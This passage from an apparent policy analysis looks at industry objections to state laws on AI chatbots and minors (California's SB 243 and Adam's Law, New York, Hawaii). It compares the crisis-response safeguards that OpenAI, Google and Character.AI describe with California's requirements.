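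The last point had some merit, because the July version set penalties of up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation. A company that negligently failed to give one notice to each of 10,000 children could have owed $50 million.

TechNet, another trade group, complained about the overlap with SB 243. A company would have had to follow two rules on reminders, two crisis protocols and two definitions of sexual content for the same conversation. TechNet also objected to applying fixed time limits to a general-purpose assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said yearly audits and risk assessments would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

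The signed law met several of these objections. It halved how often companies need an audit, exempted smaller ones until 2032, and let operators offer a child a direct crisis line instead of alerting a parent. It also removed the overlap by deleting SB 243's rules for known minors, but kept the time limits. Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill, had also asked for audits every two years, so industry pressure was not the only cause of these changes.

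In New York, the Business Council objected to an earlier version of S 9051-B because of its age checks and the possible loss of AI tutoring. California's Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute favored the New York bill and said they would support Adam's Law if it borrowed from that bill.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Hawaii legislators to protect only children under 13, as the federal law on children's online privacy does. It argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs more freedom than a 7-year-old. That is true, but a law with that age limit would not have covered Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine.

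### The cost of different state rules

Companies also complain about having to follow a different law in each state. Ambrose warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance without reliably protecting children, and NetChoice (2026) told Hawaii's legislature that the state's reporting duties and penalties would burden smaller companies most. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards, and require "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm.

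The complaint is reasonable for a small operator, which has to pay a lawyer to read a dozen laws before it can write a reminder. It is less convincing from the largest companies. OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens worldwide, which suggests that a large company can build one version for many legal systems. Few of the state rules contradict each other, so an operator can often comply everywhere by following the strictest one. For example, a reminder every hour also satisfies a rule that requires one every three hours.

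Following the strictest state's rule nationwide can still take away options that other states allow. California lets a parent turn a chatbot's memory back on, but New York does not, so a company that wanted one national product for teenagers would have to deny that choice to parents in California. A federal standard would solve this problem, but one limited to Google's list would do little about dependence on chatbots.

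### Do the safeguards match the laws?

SB 243 requires operators to publish their crisis protocols, and early versions also required an outside audit. TechNet says the legislature removed the audit requirement "following industry engagement" over the cost and the risk of disclosing trade secrets. An audit would have provided a record of whether the law worked. In 2026 TechNet argued against Adam's Law partly on the grounds that there was "no empirical record" of whether SB 243 had worked.

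Public accounts of three companies' safeguards can be compared with California's requirements. OpenAI wrote its account for customers, Google wrote its own for Hawaii's legislators, and the Assembly committee summarised Character.AI's measures. None of these accounts is the formal protocol that SB 243 requires, so the absence of a required safeguard from an account does not prove a violation.

| SB 243 requirement | OpenAI, August 2026 | Google, April 2026 | Character.AI, July 2026 |
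|---|---|---|---|
| Refer suicidal users to a crisis service | Encourages real-world support; may alert a linked parent | Immediate referral for users of any age | Crisis resources |
| Measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods | No method given | No method given | No method given |
| Tell known minors that the chatbot is an AI | Cues that consistently identify it as AI | Safeguards against claims of sentience, but no notice described | Not described |
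| Remind known minors to take a break every three hours | Break reminders, with no interval given | Not described | Screen time notifications, with no interval given |

All three accounts describe how the company responds to a crisis, but none explains how it detects one. Detection is harder, and it is what parents and researchers most need details about. "Crisis resources" could mean a prompt response to a vague hint or a link that appears only after someone types the word "suicide".

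Tests of the products are more informative than the companies' descriptions of them. In the Singapore-led study, general-purpose assistants did far better on crisis referrals than Character.AI's characters and Replika. This makes Google's account of its referrals at least plausible, but Character.AI's crisis resources seem to have reached few of the simulated users who needed them. A regulator would need to repeat the test with American accounts before accusing a company of breaking California's law.
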